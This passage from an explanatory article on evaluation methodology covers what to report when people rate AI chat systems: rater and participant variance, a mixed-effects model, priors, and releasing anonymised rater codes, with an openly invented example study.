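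These checks can't detect confounding or a shared bias. A model that attributes the raters' leniency to system B can reproduce the ratings perfectly.

### What to report

Readers can tell little about a study's precision from the number of ratings unless they also know the number of people. The table lists the main details a reader would need from the invented study.

| Detail | Invented study |
|---|---|
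| People | 40 participants, 24 raters |
| Ratings | 120 assessments, 240 ratings |
| Workload | Three raters per pair, five pairs per rater |
| Regression for the differences | `difference ~ 1 + (1 \| participant) + (1 \| rater)` |
| B's lead | 0.33, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of preferences between participants | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of preferences between raters | 0.63 |
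| Residual standard deviation | 1.26 |

In a real study, the standard deviations are estimates, so they need intervals too. A Bayesian report should also give the priors, including their scales, and the results under other reasonable priors. Readers need to know where the raters came from, how organisers assigned them to conversations, and in what order people saw the systems. NIST similarly recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions of their statistical model.

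Organisers of later studies can put the variances into the planning formula. The variances can also show why people disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divided the variation in a set of language judgements into parts for the items, the people and the relationships between them. People's stable habits contributed to the disagreement, and so did how well the person who gave a label matched the person who judged it. Item difficulty alone didn't explain most of the disagreement.

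NIST gives an example where the variation comes from AI models. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables and one about logical arguments. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent in the table set than in the logic set, but scores varied more between questions. An evaluator who can afford more testing would therefore gain more from adding new table questions than from repeating the old ones.

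Where privacy allows, organisers should also release the individual ratings with an anonymous code for each person. Other researchers need those codes to add a rater term that the original analysis left out and to check how much it changes the result. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a collection of rated AI answers, to compare pools of raters because it contains only combined scores and no rater identities.
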